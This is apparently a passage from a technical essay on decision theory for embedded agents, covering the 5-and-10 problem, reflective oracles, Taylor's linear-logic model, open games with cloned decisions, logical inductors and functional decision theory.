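No real computer can complete an unlimited search. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and showed that two FairBots with limited searches still cooperate if the limits are large enough. Neither could predict the other by simulation, since each would have to run the other's whole search within its own. They can predict each other by proof because a proof about a search can be much shorter than the search itself.

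A predictor in Newcomb's problem could also use proofs, filling the box if it proves that the agent takes one box. In the transparent variant, it could prove what the agent would do on seeing a full box without showing the agent one. This removes Neal's reason for a causal reasoner to one-box, because an agent that sees a full box no longer has to wonder whether it is in a simulation. Neal's reason applies again if the only available proof lists every step of the agent's computation, since working through such a proof is hard to distinguish from running the agent.

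### Reflective oracles

Proof search works well for two programs that both gain from agreeing. Matching pennies is harder, because one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider two deterministic players with unlimited computing power and each other's source code. These players can't predict each other, because for any pair of definite choices, one player would do better by switching. A halting oracle, which determines whether any ordinary program finishes, doesn't help, because it can't in general predict programs that use the oracle.

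A reflective oracle, which Wyeth and Hutter prefer for repairing AIXI, avoids this limit. It takes a number *p* and a program *M* that may consult the same oracle. It answers "yes" if *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p* and "no" if the probability is less than *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

This exception prevents paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and the exception allows either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that handles all such queries at once.

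In matching pennies, let player 1 choose heads with probability *a* and player 2 with probability *b*. Player 1 wins with probability *b* by choosing heads and 1 − *b* by choosing tails, so it asks the oracle which is larger. If *a* were greater than ½, player 2 would always choose tails, so player 1 would too, making *a* equal to 0. If *a* were less than ½, both would always choose heads, making *a* equal to 1. The only consistent value is therefore *a* = ½, and similar reasoning gives *b* = ½. The players' randomness comes entirely from the oracle's answers.

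Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of such a game arises from some reflective oracle. Each agent can treat the others as ordinary parts of its environment and needs no separate list of players. In this respect, reflective oracles suit embedded agents better than ordinary game theory does.

The oracle makes predictions consistent, but the agents in this model follow causal decision theory. To evaluate an action, the model replaces the agent's output with that action and leaves everything else unchanged, including the oracle's answers about the agent's program. A prediction therefore doesn't change with the action being considered, so the agents defect against a twin and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even if the predictor consults the oracle about them.

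### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* changes this part of the model by having agents consider whole universes that include themselves. Like Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI, these agents predict their own actions along with their perceptions. An agent can then treat its action as evidence about the rest of the universe, as in evidential decision theory, which makes cooperating with a twin the better choice.

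Such an agent doesn't need to see the other's source code. Like AIXI, it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both. The agent therefore starts out expecting some similarity between itself and its surroundings. This is a possible mathematical basis for logical dependence, although the agent represents that dependence only as a correlation.

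The agents' predictions have to cover universes that contain other agents making the same kind of predictions. Reflective oracles can achieve this, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes an alternative called the "reflective universal inductor". This is an average over universes whose programs can query the inductor's predictions. The definition is circular, but the paper proves that at least one solution exists and leaves open whether there is only one.

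If a program might never finish, a reflective oracle arbitrarily assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1, while the inductor leaves it out. But agents using the inductor must all start with the same prior beliefs and can consult it only a limited number of times per action, which limits how many steps ahead they can plan. Agents using reflective oracles can have different priors and plan ahead without limit.

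The paper proves that, under certain conditions, its agents eventually act almost optimally given their beliefs, and that experience doesn't contradict those beliefs. This doesn't guarantee cooperation, because an agent that always defects may never find out what its twin would have done if the agent had cooperated.

### No result, a random result or a proof

The earlier two-function loop, in which the agent and the predictor call each other, gives a way to compare these methods. One agent follows the prediction, taking one box if it expects the box to be full and both otherwise. A contrary agent does the opposite. Applying each method to both agents gives these payoffs, assuming that arithmetic proves only true statements and that proof searches have no time limit:

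| Method | Agent follows the prediction | Agent contradicts the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Each runs the other | No result | No result |
| Both consult a reflective oracle | 1000, 1, or 500.5 on average | 500.5 on average |
| Proof search, box empty unless there is a proof of one-boxing | 1000 | 0, prediction wrong |
| Proof search, box full unless there is a proof of two-boxing | 1001, prediction wrong | 1000 |

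The first row is the deadlock that a least fixed point represents as ⊥. It requires only ordinary computers but can't distinguish the two agents.

The oracle does distinguish the agent that follows the prediction from the agent that does the opposite. For the agent that follows it, a definite "one", a definite "both" and a fair coin toss are all consistent, so the result depends on which oracle the modeller chooses. For the contrary agent, only the coin toss is consistent. If the agent and the predictor consult the oracle separately, the prediction is right half the time.

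In the proof-search rows, both agents look for a proof that the box is full and act as if it were empty when they find none. Under the first filling rule, the agent that follows the prediction gets a full box, by Löb's theorem. The contrary agent one-boxes only if there is no proof that the box is full. Arithmetic can't prove any statement unprovable, because that would prove arithmetic consistent. The predictor therefore can't prove that the contrary agent will one-box, so it leaves the box empty. The contrary agent finds no proof that the box is full, takes one box and gets nothing.

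Under the other filling rule, the box is full only if there is no proof of two-boxing, so neither agent can prove that it is full. The contrary agent takes one box, as before, and now receives 1000. The agent that follows the prediction takes both boxes, but the predictor can't prove this, so the agent receives 1001. Proof search always gives a definite result here, but each rule makes the predictor wrong about one of the two agents.

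## Agents that reason about their own source code

A predictor can work out what an agent will do by searching for proofs about the agent's source code. An agent that knows its own source code can search for proofs about itself in the same way, and this can mislead it even if nothing else is predicting it.

### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two programs that can refer to each other's source code. Simplified, they look like this:

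```
def world():
    return 10 if agent() == "ten" else 5

def agent():
    if search_for_proof_that_five_pays_more():
        return "five"
    return "ten"
```

The search looks for a proof of "if the agent takes five, it gets *x*, and if it takes ten, it gets *y*", for some *x* greater than *y*. If the search runs for long enough, it finds such a proof and the agent takes the five. This is surprising because the ten is worth more, so we would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten.

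Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes five, it gets 5, and if it takes ten, it gets 0". The faulty reasoning has five steps:

1. Suppose *P* has a proof.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
3. The agent gets 5, so the first half of *P* is true. The second half is also true, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the ten.
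4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the source code of the two programs, so the proof system can reproduce them. It therefore proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves *P*. The agent finds this proof and takes the five.

Every step is valid, and *P* is true. The agent's mistake is to treat "if I take ten, I get 0" as information about the ten-dollar bill, when the statement is true only because the agent doesn't take that bill. Acting on the statement keeps it true, so the agent can't correct the mistake by thinking longer. The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version. An agent that knows it always maximises money reasons that if it chose the five, the five would have to be worth more than the ten, and concludes that it should choose the five.

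Checking proofs carefully doesn't help either. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev describes an agent that acts on another program's proof only if the proof is valid. The other program can still supply a valid proof that makes the agent take the five.

Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that their example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the five whenever its search succeeds. An agent that looked for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, would take the ten, because the direct proof is very short. But if the world performs a long calculation before paying out 10, the direct proof has to cover that calculation, while the faulty one can skip it and may be shorter. Slepnev adds that if the calculation ended in a payment of 0, the faulty proof could lead the agent to the right choice for the wrong reason.

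Uncertainty does not reliably solve this, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that case. Demski and Garrabrant also imagine an agent that always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly only because it would be malfunctioning if it did.

Agents could instead try each action at random now and then, but the results may not show what happens when they take the action on purpose. For example, an employer who can read a security guard's source code might not foresee a single random theft, but would foresee a policy of stealing.

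### Playing chicken with the universe

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) traces the problem to comparing actions. An agent that accepts any action it can prove will earn at least 7 avoids this, because it relies only on a statement about the action it takes. An agent that compares its options also relies on statements about actions it doesn't take, and these can be true merely because it doesn't take them.

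Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy for agents that do compare. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. This is known as "playing chicken with the universe". If the proof system proves only true statements, no such proof exists, so the agent never has to act on this rule. The faulty argument no longer works, because it would include a proof that the agent leaves the ten, and the agent would respond by taking the ten.

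*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that something like this rule is unavoidable for one simple class of agents. For each action, such an agent checks a list of payoffs in order and stops at the first one it can prove the action leads to. It uses a halting oracle to determine which statements are provable. If the list for taking the five starts with 5 and the list for taking the ten starts with 0, the agent takes the five.

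If both lists start with an impossibly high payoff, the agent gets the payoff of ten. A proof that the agent won't take an action would also prove that the action leads to the impossible payoff. The agent would then take such an action, so the proof system would have proved something false. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent is sure to get the best available payoff only if every list starts with an impossible payoff or with the highest possible one.

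Benson-Tilsen still finds the remedy unattractive. The agent sabotages its self-knowledge, and it might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. An agent that is certain it will take the five can't calculate the expected payoff of taking the ten, because the calculation would divide zero by zero.

### Taylor's model in linear logic

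Jessica Taylor models the problem in linear logic, where using a formula can consume it. The agent starts with a resource called `Start`, and taking either action consumes it. *M* is the agent's source code, and `Ret(M, "five")` means that *M* returns "five".

| | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the bill | `Start ⊸ End ⊗ $5 ⊗ ITookFive` | `Start ⊸ End ⊗ $10 ⊗ ITookTen` |
| Learning what *M* returns | `ITookFive → Ret(M, "five")` | `ITookTen → Ret(M, "ten")` |

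The agent looks for a proof of `Start ⊸ End ⊗ $X` with *X* as large as possible. Using a rule from the first row means taking the corresponding bill, so each proof is also a plan, and the best plan is to take the $10 bill.

The rules in the second row express the agent's belief that *M* is its own program. Taking a bill gives the agent a token, `ITookFive` or `ITookTen`, which lets it conclude what *M* returns. It can't draw this conclusion before it acts, because it might then do the opposite of what *M* returns, which would contradict the rules. Taylor therefore rules out a fixed time limit for *M*, since a limit would let the agent run *M* to the end and learn its own choice in advance. If the agent never acts, it never receives a token, and *M* never returns anything.

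Suppose something nevertheless assures the agent, before it acts, that *M* returns "five". The agent can then reason as follows:

1. If I take the ten, I get ten dollars and the token `ITookTen`.
2. From the token, I can conclude that *M* returns "ten".
3. This contradicts the assurance that *M* returns "five".
4. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that I get a million dollars.

The agent has now proved that taking the ten guarantees a million dollars, while taking the five guarantees only five dollars. An agent that maximises its guaranteed payoff will therefore take the ten, so any assurance that it will take the five is false.

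The same argument applies if the two bills are swapped. An agent assured that it will take the ten could prove that taking the five guarantees a million, and would take the five. The agent therefore can't know its choice in advance, even when that choice is the best one, although an outsider might. Taylor points out that some agents would behave differently. Suppose an agent is assured that it will take the five, and avoids the ten because a contradiction might also mean the worst possible payoff. It would take the five, which would make the assurance true.

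### Counterfactuals as part of the reasoning

According to Taylor, if the agent takes the ten, there is no fact about what would have happened if it had taken the five, because each action needs `Start` and there is only one `Start`. But before acting, the agent can construct one proof that uses the five and another that uses the ten. The alternatives exist in its reasoning, which allows more possibilities than can actually happen.

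Linear logic can express both options in a single formula, `Start ⊸ (End ⊗ $5) & (End ⊗ $10)`. Taylor does not use this formula, but it fits the same reading, because anyone who uses it must choose one side and give up the other.

Taylor had already discussed this view in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, under the name "counterfactual nonrealism". The view's main weakness is that what counts as possible depends on who is reasoning and when. Someone who knows that the agent took the ten can prove any claim about what follows from its taking the five, which makes it hard for one agent to judge another's decision.

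In Taylor's other alternative, an agent that acted differently would have had different source code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a similar idea. When one of its agents considers an action that its current policy never takes, it infers that it must be in a different universe. With this reasoning, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

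A commenter on Taylor's post objected that a world where the agent has different code might also differ in irrelevant ways. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that turning left brings higher rewards. The most likely world where its code makes it turn right might be a strange one with enormous rewards, so turning right would look attractive for no good reason. Taylor came to think this approach works less well than it first seemed, and because of the linear-logic model, she moved tentatively back towards nonrealism.

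*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* also argues that an agent should not have to consider things it believes to be impossible. Partly for this reason, it favours the Jeffrey–Bolker framework over classical decision theory.

### Does linear logic add anything?

Taylor acknowledges that her fix for the faulty proof is essentially the one in Benson-Tilsen's paper. If an agent could prove that it won't take an action, it could also prove that the action has an unlimited payoff, so it would take the action. One reader therefore wondered what the linear logic was for.

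Taylor gave three advantages of this model. It doesn't need the infinite search for proofs that earlier proof-based theories required. An agent that doesn't know its own source code can also use the model, but such an agent can't take account of dependence that comes from the code. Problems with several steps are easier to state, because each step uses up one situation and produces the next. For example, a rule that exchanges ten dollars for lunch can follow the rule for taking the ten dollars, so the agent can't count both the lunch and the money.

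Playing chicken, the known cure, fails in *Troll Bridge*. Crossing a bridge normally yields 10 and staying put yields 0, but a troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses and its proof system is inconsistent. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing yields −10. It would cross only if it had also proved that crossing yields some other amount, or if it played chicken after proving that it wouldn't cross. In either case its proof system is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, and it stays put. Taylor concedes that this is a problem for agents that play chicken.

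The same reader raised a more basic objection, that linearity seems to work against logical dependence. If an agent can use the fact "my program one-boxes" only once, it can't use it both in the predictor's reasoning and in its own choice. But Taylor's tokens and the conclusions about *M* are ordinary facts, which the agent can copy or ignore as often as it likes. Only `Start`, `End` and the money are single-use. This answers the objection, but it also means that the linear part of the model contributes nothing to prediction.

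A more radical approach is to restrict the logic so that the faulty proof is impossible. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) does something like this by changing the rules for knowledge and belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. However, two FairBots rely on Löb's theorem to cooperate, so the change also removes their basis for cooperating.

In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, Leong doubts that the problem calls for a new formalism. He thinks it arises because people use the "if" of logic instead of the "if" in "what would happen if", so they can reuse existing proof systems. Almost any other approach would avoid the faulty proof, so avoiding it is little evidence that an approach is right. Leong would prefer a philosophical case for the model.

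Taylor replied that the faulty proof was a side issue, which is why it was in an appendix. The aim was a precise framework in which an agent has choices and believes those choices match the output of a particular program. Leong accepted that the problem was broader than he had realised, since it also affects evidential agents that are certain of their own actions, but he still thought it was hard only for certain kinds of system. He also cautioned that an agent may model itself as free without believing it is, just as someone can round numbers to simplify a sum without believing they are whole.

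Leong is right that the faulty proof is easy to avoid. In *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, the agent imagines replacing itself with a program that always makes a given choice, then looks for proofs about that program. These proofs are simple and never refer to the agent's own reasoning, so it takes the ten. But a commenter pointed out that this is essentially causal decision theory, and the post concedes that the agent defects against an opponent that would cooperate only in return for cooperation. Replacing the agent's program doesn't change copies of it elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen keeps the harder kind of reasoning because he wants to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves.

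### Where the twins' dependence comes from

Taylor's *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism* discusses the twin prisoner's dilemma informally. The agent believes that it runs on one computer and that a second computer has the same initial state, follows the same dynamics and receives the same observations. The agent concludes that both computers cooperate if it cooperates and both defect if it defects, so it cooperates.

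Taylor doesn't write this out in linear logic, but the rules for the bills are easy to adapt. Here `Claim` is a single-use right to whatever the twin's move pays, and amounts are in thousands of dollars:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | `Start ⊸ Claim ⊗ ICooperated` | `Start ⊸ Claim ⊗ $1 ⊗ IDefected` |
| Learning what *M* returns | `ICooperated → Ret(M, "cooperate")` | `IDefected → Ret(M, "defect")` |
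| Payment for the twin's move | `Claim ⊗ Ret(M, "cooperate") ⊸ End ⊗ $1000` | `Claim ⊗ Ret(M, "defect") ⊸ End` |

Cooperating guarantees 1000 and defecting guarantees 1, so the agent cooperates. The single-use `Claim` stops it from collecting the 1000 more than once. The agent uses the fact about *M* only once, to settle the payment, because the action itself consumed `Start`. So even if such facts were single-use, the agent would need to copy this one only if a second twin or predictor also depended on *M*.

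The last row links the twins by making the payment for the *twin's* move depend on what *M* returns. Suppose this row instead used another program, *N*, and the agent knew only that *N* would return one answer or the other. Defecting would then guarantee at least 1 and cooperating would guarantee nothing, so the agent would defect. It would cooperate again if given a rule that *N* returns whatever *M* returns, but the modeller has to supply that rule.

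If the contents of the box depend on what *M* returns, Newcomb's problem works the same way and the agent one-boxes. The agent does worse in the transparent variant. If it saw a full box, it could infer that *M* one-boxes on seeing a full box. As with the bills, it could then prove that taking both boxes guarantees a million dollars or any other sum, and it would take both. An accurate predictor therefore never shows this agent a full box, so the agent sees an empty box, takes both and receives 1.

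## Shared computations and the limits of interaction models

In Taylor's model, the twins cooperate only because the modeller adds a rule linking the payment for one twin's move to the other's program. Open games have no built-in link of this kind either, and their rule for combining players shows why.

### The twins as an open game

Place two decisions side by side and connect their moves to the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. When Hedges combines two games, he builds the first player's continuation by inserting the second player's strategy into the joint payoff function. If *U*₁(*x*, *y*) is the first twin's payoff and the second twin plays *y*, the first twin's continuation is *k*₁(*x*) = *U*₁(*x*, *y*), with *y* fixed:

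| Second twin's strategy | *k*₁(cooperate) | *k*₁(defect) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1000 | 1001 |
| Defect | 0 | 1 |

Defecting is better by 1 in both rows. The same holds for the second twin, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

Capucci (2022), in *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games*, isolates this step and calls it the "Nashator". It takes the players' current moves and their joint payoff function, and gives each player a payoff function that depends only on that player's own move. Capucci remarks that the Nashator "breaks coalitions". If both twins are cooperating, each twin's function has two entries, 1000 for cooperating and 1001 for defecting. Neither function includes the payoff for mutual defection, so the Nashator removes the comparison between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is the only one that would favour cooperation.

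Players with identical interests can still do worse than a single player who makes all their decisions. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which the first and third players always receive the same reward. They can get stuck in a poor equilibrium because escaping it requires both to change their moves. A single player making both decisions would change both moves and do better.

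### One choice copied to two decisions

Later versions of open games separate the players from the "arena", the part of the game that turns moves into payoffs. Each decision in the arena takes its strategy as a parameter, which a player outside the arena supplies.

*Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. If a separate player makes each decision, both defect. If a single player makes both decisions and maximises the sum of the payoffs, that player cooperates in both. For the twins, the sum is 2000 if both cooperate, 1001 if only one does and 2 if neither does.

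That player could still choose different moves for the two decisions, which deterministic twins can't do. If a lone defector received 2500 instead of 1001, the mixed outcomes would have the highest sum, so the player would have one twin defect and the other cooperate. Modeling copies of one program requires a link that makes both decisions the same. The paper on extensive form games has one, an operation called "clone" that copies a single move to two decisions. The paper uses it to model players who can't tell two positions apart and so have to make the same move in both.

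Neither paper applies clone to the twins. If clone were applied, the player would choose one move for both decisions. Each twin would then receive 1000 if the player cooperates and 1 if the player defects, so the player would cooperate.

Machine learning has the same device, called weight tying. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces fake images and another, the discriminator, scores how realistic images look. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once for fake images and once for real ones. Capucci, Gavranović and their co-authors copy one set of parameters to both places, and training then adds the two gradients, which measure how the score changes with the parameters.

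The same approach applies to the twins' payoffs. If the first twin cooperates with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the first twin's expected payoff is 1000*q* + 1 − *p*. This changes at a rate of −1 with respect to *p* and 1000 with respect to *q*. If the parameters are not tied, each twin responds only to the effect of its own parameter and defects. Tying them adds the two rates, giving 999, so the twins cooperate.

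Clone also works in the transparent variant of Newcomb's problem. It copies the agent's reply to a full box and sends the copy to the predictor, which fills the box if that reply is "one-box". Each strategy then gets the same payoff as it would against a perfect predictor. Unlike in the feedback loop, the agent can look into the box before it moves.

### Who ties the decisions together

In the talk *Games with players*, Capucci (2021) explains that a modeller can build an arena piece by piece, but not the agents, because one agent may act at several causally distant points. The modeller therefore has to specify which decisions belong to the same agent. Capucci, Gavranović and their co-authors remark in a footnote that agency is a property of the model, not of the system.

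Choosing the wiring therefore also means choosing a decision theory, as choosing the columns did in a Cartesian frame. The twins follow causal decision theory if they have two separate parameters, and do what functional decision theory recommends if one parameter is copied to both.

Copying the parameter is easy to defend when two computers run the same deterministic program on the same input, because no change to that program could make only one of them defect. It is harder to defend for two people. Neal thinks people in a prisoner's dilemma should defect. In the forum discussion *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals*, a commenter argues that two agents can make different choices in the same situation without logical contradiction, which is true of people but not of deterministic copies.

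Capucci's 2022 talk raises a further problem for embedded agents. In open games with separate players, a player's comparison of alternatives happens outside the system being modelled. Capucci brings it inside by having the arena send back, instead of a single payoff, a function that gives the payoff for each possible change of move. The player can then be one more component of the system. But the Nashator still divides this feedback into a separate function for each player, and neither twin's function gives the payoff for changing both moves. The modeller therefore has to link the twins' moves before the Nashator divides the feedback.

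### Dependence without a call

Copying a parameter is straightforward when both twins run the same text. Vladimir Nesov, in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), considers a predictor that runs different code. In the units used here, his second version of Newcomb's problem is:

```
def world2():
    box = 1000 if agent2() == "one" else 0
    return box if agent() == "one" else box + 1
```

The program `agent2` gives the same answer as `agent` but needn't resemble it in any other way. Replacing each call to `agent` with a constant gave the right answer for the five-line predictor, but it fails here because the answer from `agent2` doesn't change with the constant. Two-boxing therefore looks better by 1.

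Nesov concludes that the agent should use the definitions of itself and the world to work out where its decision matters, instead of being given a list as part of the problem. The agent and the world are programs without inputs, which Nesov calls "constant programs", so each has only one possible result. But the agent usually can't work out its own result before deciding, and it can make a statement such as "`agent` returns 'one'" true by choosing that action. If it can prove that `agent2` always agrees with `agent`, it can also prove that returning "one" implies a payoff of 1000 and returning "both" implies a payoff of 1, so it takes one box.

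Game semantics does not preserve this dependence. If `agent2` returns "one", `world2` queries the agent once and returns 1000 or 1001. A world with a permanently full box does the same, so the two have the same strategy. The original predictor called `agent` twice, and both calls appeared in the exchange between world and agent. In `world2`, the prediction is an internal calculation, so the exchange shows only its effect on the payoffs.

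Nesov's method needs a proof that the programs agree. Suppose `agent2` uses a shortcut that has matched `agent` in a million tests and will always match it, but nobody has found a proof. An agent that relies on proofs may then be unable to connect its choice to the box's contents. An open game doesn't help, because the modeller must either assume the unproved link by copying one parameter to both programs or treat the programs as independent by giving them separate parameters.

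The problem gets worse if the programs agree only most of the time, because how often they have agreed in the past doesn't determine how to connect them. Suppose the second twin makes the same choice as the first with probability 0.9, whatever the first twin does. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 900 and defecting 101. Now consider two unrelated programs that each cooperate at random 95 per cent of the time. They also agree about 90 per cent of the time, but changing the first has no effect on the second, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 950 and defecting 951.

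### Two programs for one digit of π

The trouble with `world2` affects any semantics in which the meaning of a finished calculation is just its result. Let P and Q be programs that use different formulas to compute the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰. Suppose that the digit is 7, though nobody knows this, and let S be a program that simply returns 7. The argument has five premises:

1. The meaning of a program that takes no input and returns a number is the answer it gives.
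2. P, Q and S all answer 7, so they have the same meaning.
3. Whatever a semantics determines about a program depends only on the program's meaning.
4. Someone who hasn't computed the digit should give a probability of about one tenth to P answering 7, but should be certain that S does.
5. If P had answered 8, Q would have answered 8 too, but S would still have answered 7.

The first three premises imply that the semantics can't treat P and S differently, but the last two require it to. Such a semantics therefore can't represent either uncertainty about the result of a calculation or what would follow if the result were different.

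The first premise holds for game semantics, even though game semantics distinguishes *x* + *x* from a program that doubles *x*. Those programs differ in how often they query their environment for *x*, whereas P and Q make no queries, so their strategies contain only the answer. In his games with feedback, Hedges similarly hides all the intermediate rounds and keeps only the final values.

The second premise follows from the example. The third expresses the main purpose of such a semantics, which is to let programmers replace part of a program with an equivalent part without checking the rest of the program.

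A reasoner with unlimited computing power could reject the fourth premise, since it would already know the digit. An embedded agent can't, because it is smaller than its world and has to act before finishing all the calculations that matter to it.

The fifth premise is the easiest to dispute because it supposes something impossible. On David Lewis's standard analysis, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in the closest possible worlds where its "if" part holds. There are no possible worlds where P answers 8, so every statement beginning "if P had answered 8" is true, including "if P had answered 8, S would have answered 8." Some philosophers add impossible worlds to avoid this, and logicians are still working on these conditionals, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). But someone who rejects all such counterfactuals still has to explain the uncertainty in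 the fourth premise.

### Keeping the text, the cost or a probability

One response is to keep the program's text as part of its meaning. This separates P from S and identifies exact copies, but it doesn't show that P and Q belong together, because their texts differ.

It does let us consistently imagine P answering 8, by changing P's code. A comment on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* prefers changing the code to imagining that the same code runs differently, because changing the code avoids a logical contradiction. But if only P's code changes, Q still answers 7.

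The modeller could instead rewrite both programs to read the digit from one shared definition, and then vary that definition. This amounts to copying a parameter. It can represent uncertainty by giving each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth and sending the same digit to both programs. However, the modeller has to know the programs are linked before rewriting them. If the shared definition is of π itself, changing it also changes every other program that uses π.

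Counting the steps in a calculation also separates P from S, since P needs an enormous number and S needs one. That explains why someone might know one result and not the other. But a program for the next digit of π would take about as many steps as P, so similar step counts don't show which programs must agree. Restoring the intermediate rounds that Hedges hides doesn't show this either. Until they finish, P, Q and the program for the next digit all have the value ⊥, "no result", which doesn't indicate that two of them will match.

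A more promising approach is to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In 2016, Garrabrant and co-authors introduced the "logical inductor", an algorithm that does this by running a kind of market. Each day, it sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement, while a slower process searches for proofs. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is proved and 0 if it is disproved. By definition, no trader using an efficient algorithm can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

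Suppose P and Q can compute any digit of π and have matched at every position anyone has checked. If the inductor kept underpricing their agreement at later positions, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying it. The price of agreement therefore approaches 1, even if nobody has proved that P and Q are equivalent. The inductor can price both "P answers 7" and "P and Q both answer 7" at about 0.1, whereas the second price would be about 0.01 if the two digits were unrelated. If two programs disagree a tenth of the time with no detectable pattern, the price of agreement should settle near 0.9.

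A logical inductor assigns prices to statements about programs. These prices represent the uncertainty that finished results leave out, including cases where two programs agree but no proof is known. The inductor's guarantees apply only in the long run, so they don't establish that its price for a particular digit is accurate. It also works with statements about programs rather than with what the programs compute, so it can price the same claim about P and S differently even if the two programs agree. It can be used alongside an interaction model without changing the model itself.

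Even good probabilities don't determine what would follow from a different result. Another comment on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* illustrates this with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did" is a reasonable inference from Kennedy's death. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much more doubtful claim about what would have happened.

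*Operationalizing FDT* (2026), a forum post, describes a decision that depends on this difference. You find a proof that you will either die soon or set fire to ten dollars, but not both. Burning the money would do nothing to save you. But conditional on burning it, you are certain not to die soon, so an agent that relies on conditional probabilities burns it.

### What functional decision theory requires

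Functional decision theory needs the stronger kind of claim. Levinstein and Soares explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the theory treats all implementations of the agent's decision function as having the same output, even in hypothetical cases. To apply it, someone has to identify the function, find every part of the world that implements it, and determine what else would change if the function's output changed.

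Clone can represent the result of this work but doesn't help with doing it. It also doesn't record why two decisions match. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* notes that subjunctive dependence can arise with or without a causal link. The same copied parameter can represent both cases.

One objection is that a physical system may not determine which function it implements. To describe a brain's physical process as a function, we have to know what the brain would have done with other inputs. The function then summarises those hypothetical facts and can't explain them. Inaccurate simulations also pose a problem. A slightly inaccurate simulation of an agent computes a slightly different function, so on a strict reading of the theory there is no dependence between the agent and the simulation, even though the simulation might predict the agent's choice almost perfectly.

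The best-known objection to functional decision theory accepts its account of dependence but disputes its advice. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* gives a version in which a predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases puts a bomb in the left box if it expects you to choose the right one, and leaves the left box empty if it expects you to choose the left. You see a bomb in the left box. Choosing the right box is safe but costs a little. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your actions again. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even though you will burn to death if you do.

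The theory recommends taking the left box despite the bomb because it evaluates the whole policy. An agent that would take the left box even on seeing a bomb almost never sees one and almost always avoids the small cost of the right box, while an agent that would switch almost always pays it. The first policy is better on average if that cost is greater than a trillion-trillionth of the loss from dying. The same reasoning favours one-boxing when the agent can see that the box is full, but the stakes here are much higher. Critics think the agent should use what it sees, while supporters think doing so would make it the kind of agent that usually pays.

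### Forgetting what the choice determines

*Operationalizing FDT* tries to turn the theory into a procedure. It represents logical facts as a graph, in which an arrow from one fact to another means the second depends on the first. Causal decision theorists evaluate an action with a "do-operator", which sets a variable to a chosen value and removes the arrows leading into it. The post looks for a version of this operator that works for facts about computations.

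*Operationalizing FDT* uses Parfit's hitchhiker as its main example. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if they predict that you will pay on arrival. The rescue is worth 1000 and paying costs 1. According to the paper, functional decision theory should support the reasoning that paying leads to a total of 999 and refusing leads to 0. This is difficult because, by the time you choose, you are already in town and know that the driver rescued you.

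With physical causes, this difficulty doesn't arise, because the effects of an action are in the future and nobody has observed them yet. In a graph of logical facts, you can observe that you are in town even though this depends on whether your algorithm pays. The post therefore considers an operator that also forgets every observation that depends on the choice. Cutting arrows and forgetting observations are separate steps, so there are four combinations:

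| | Keep the observations | Forget those that depend on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Keep incoming arrows | Doesn't pay (evidential decision theory) | Pays |

The post leaves open which of the two versions that pay is better. In the transparent variant of Newcomb's problem, both versions would forget that the box is full and then take one box. They would also forget the bomb, so the proposal doesn't answer the objection based on it.

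The other half of the proposal is a way to find the graph. Statisticians can partly recover a causal graph by checking which variables become independent once others are known. The post suggests doing the same with an agent's probabilities for logical facts. This fails once the agent knows the facts, because nothing is left to vary, so the agent has to return to a state in which it was still uncertain. A logical inductor keeps a dated series of prices and could use those from an earlier day.

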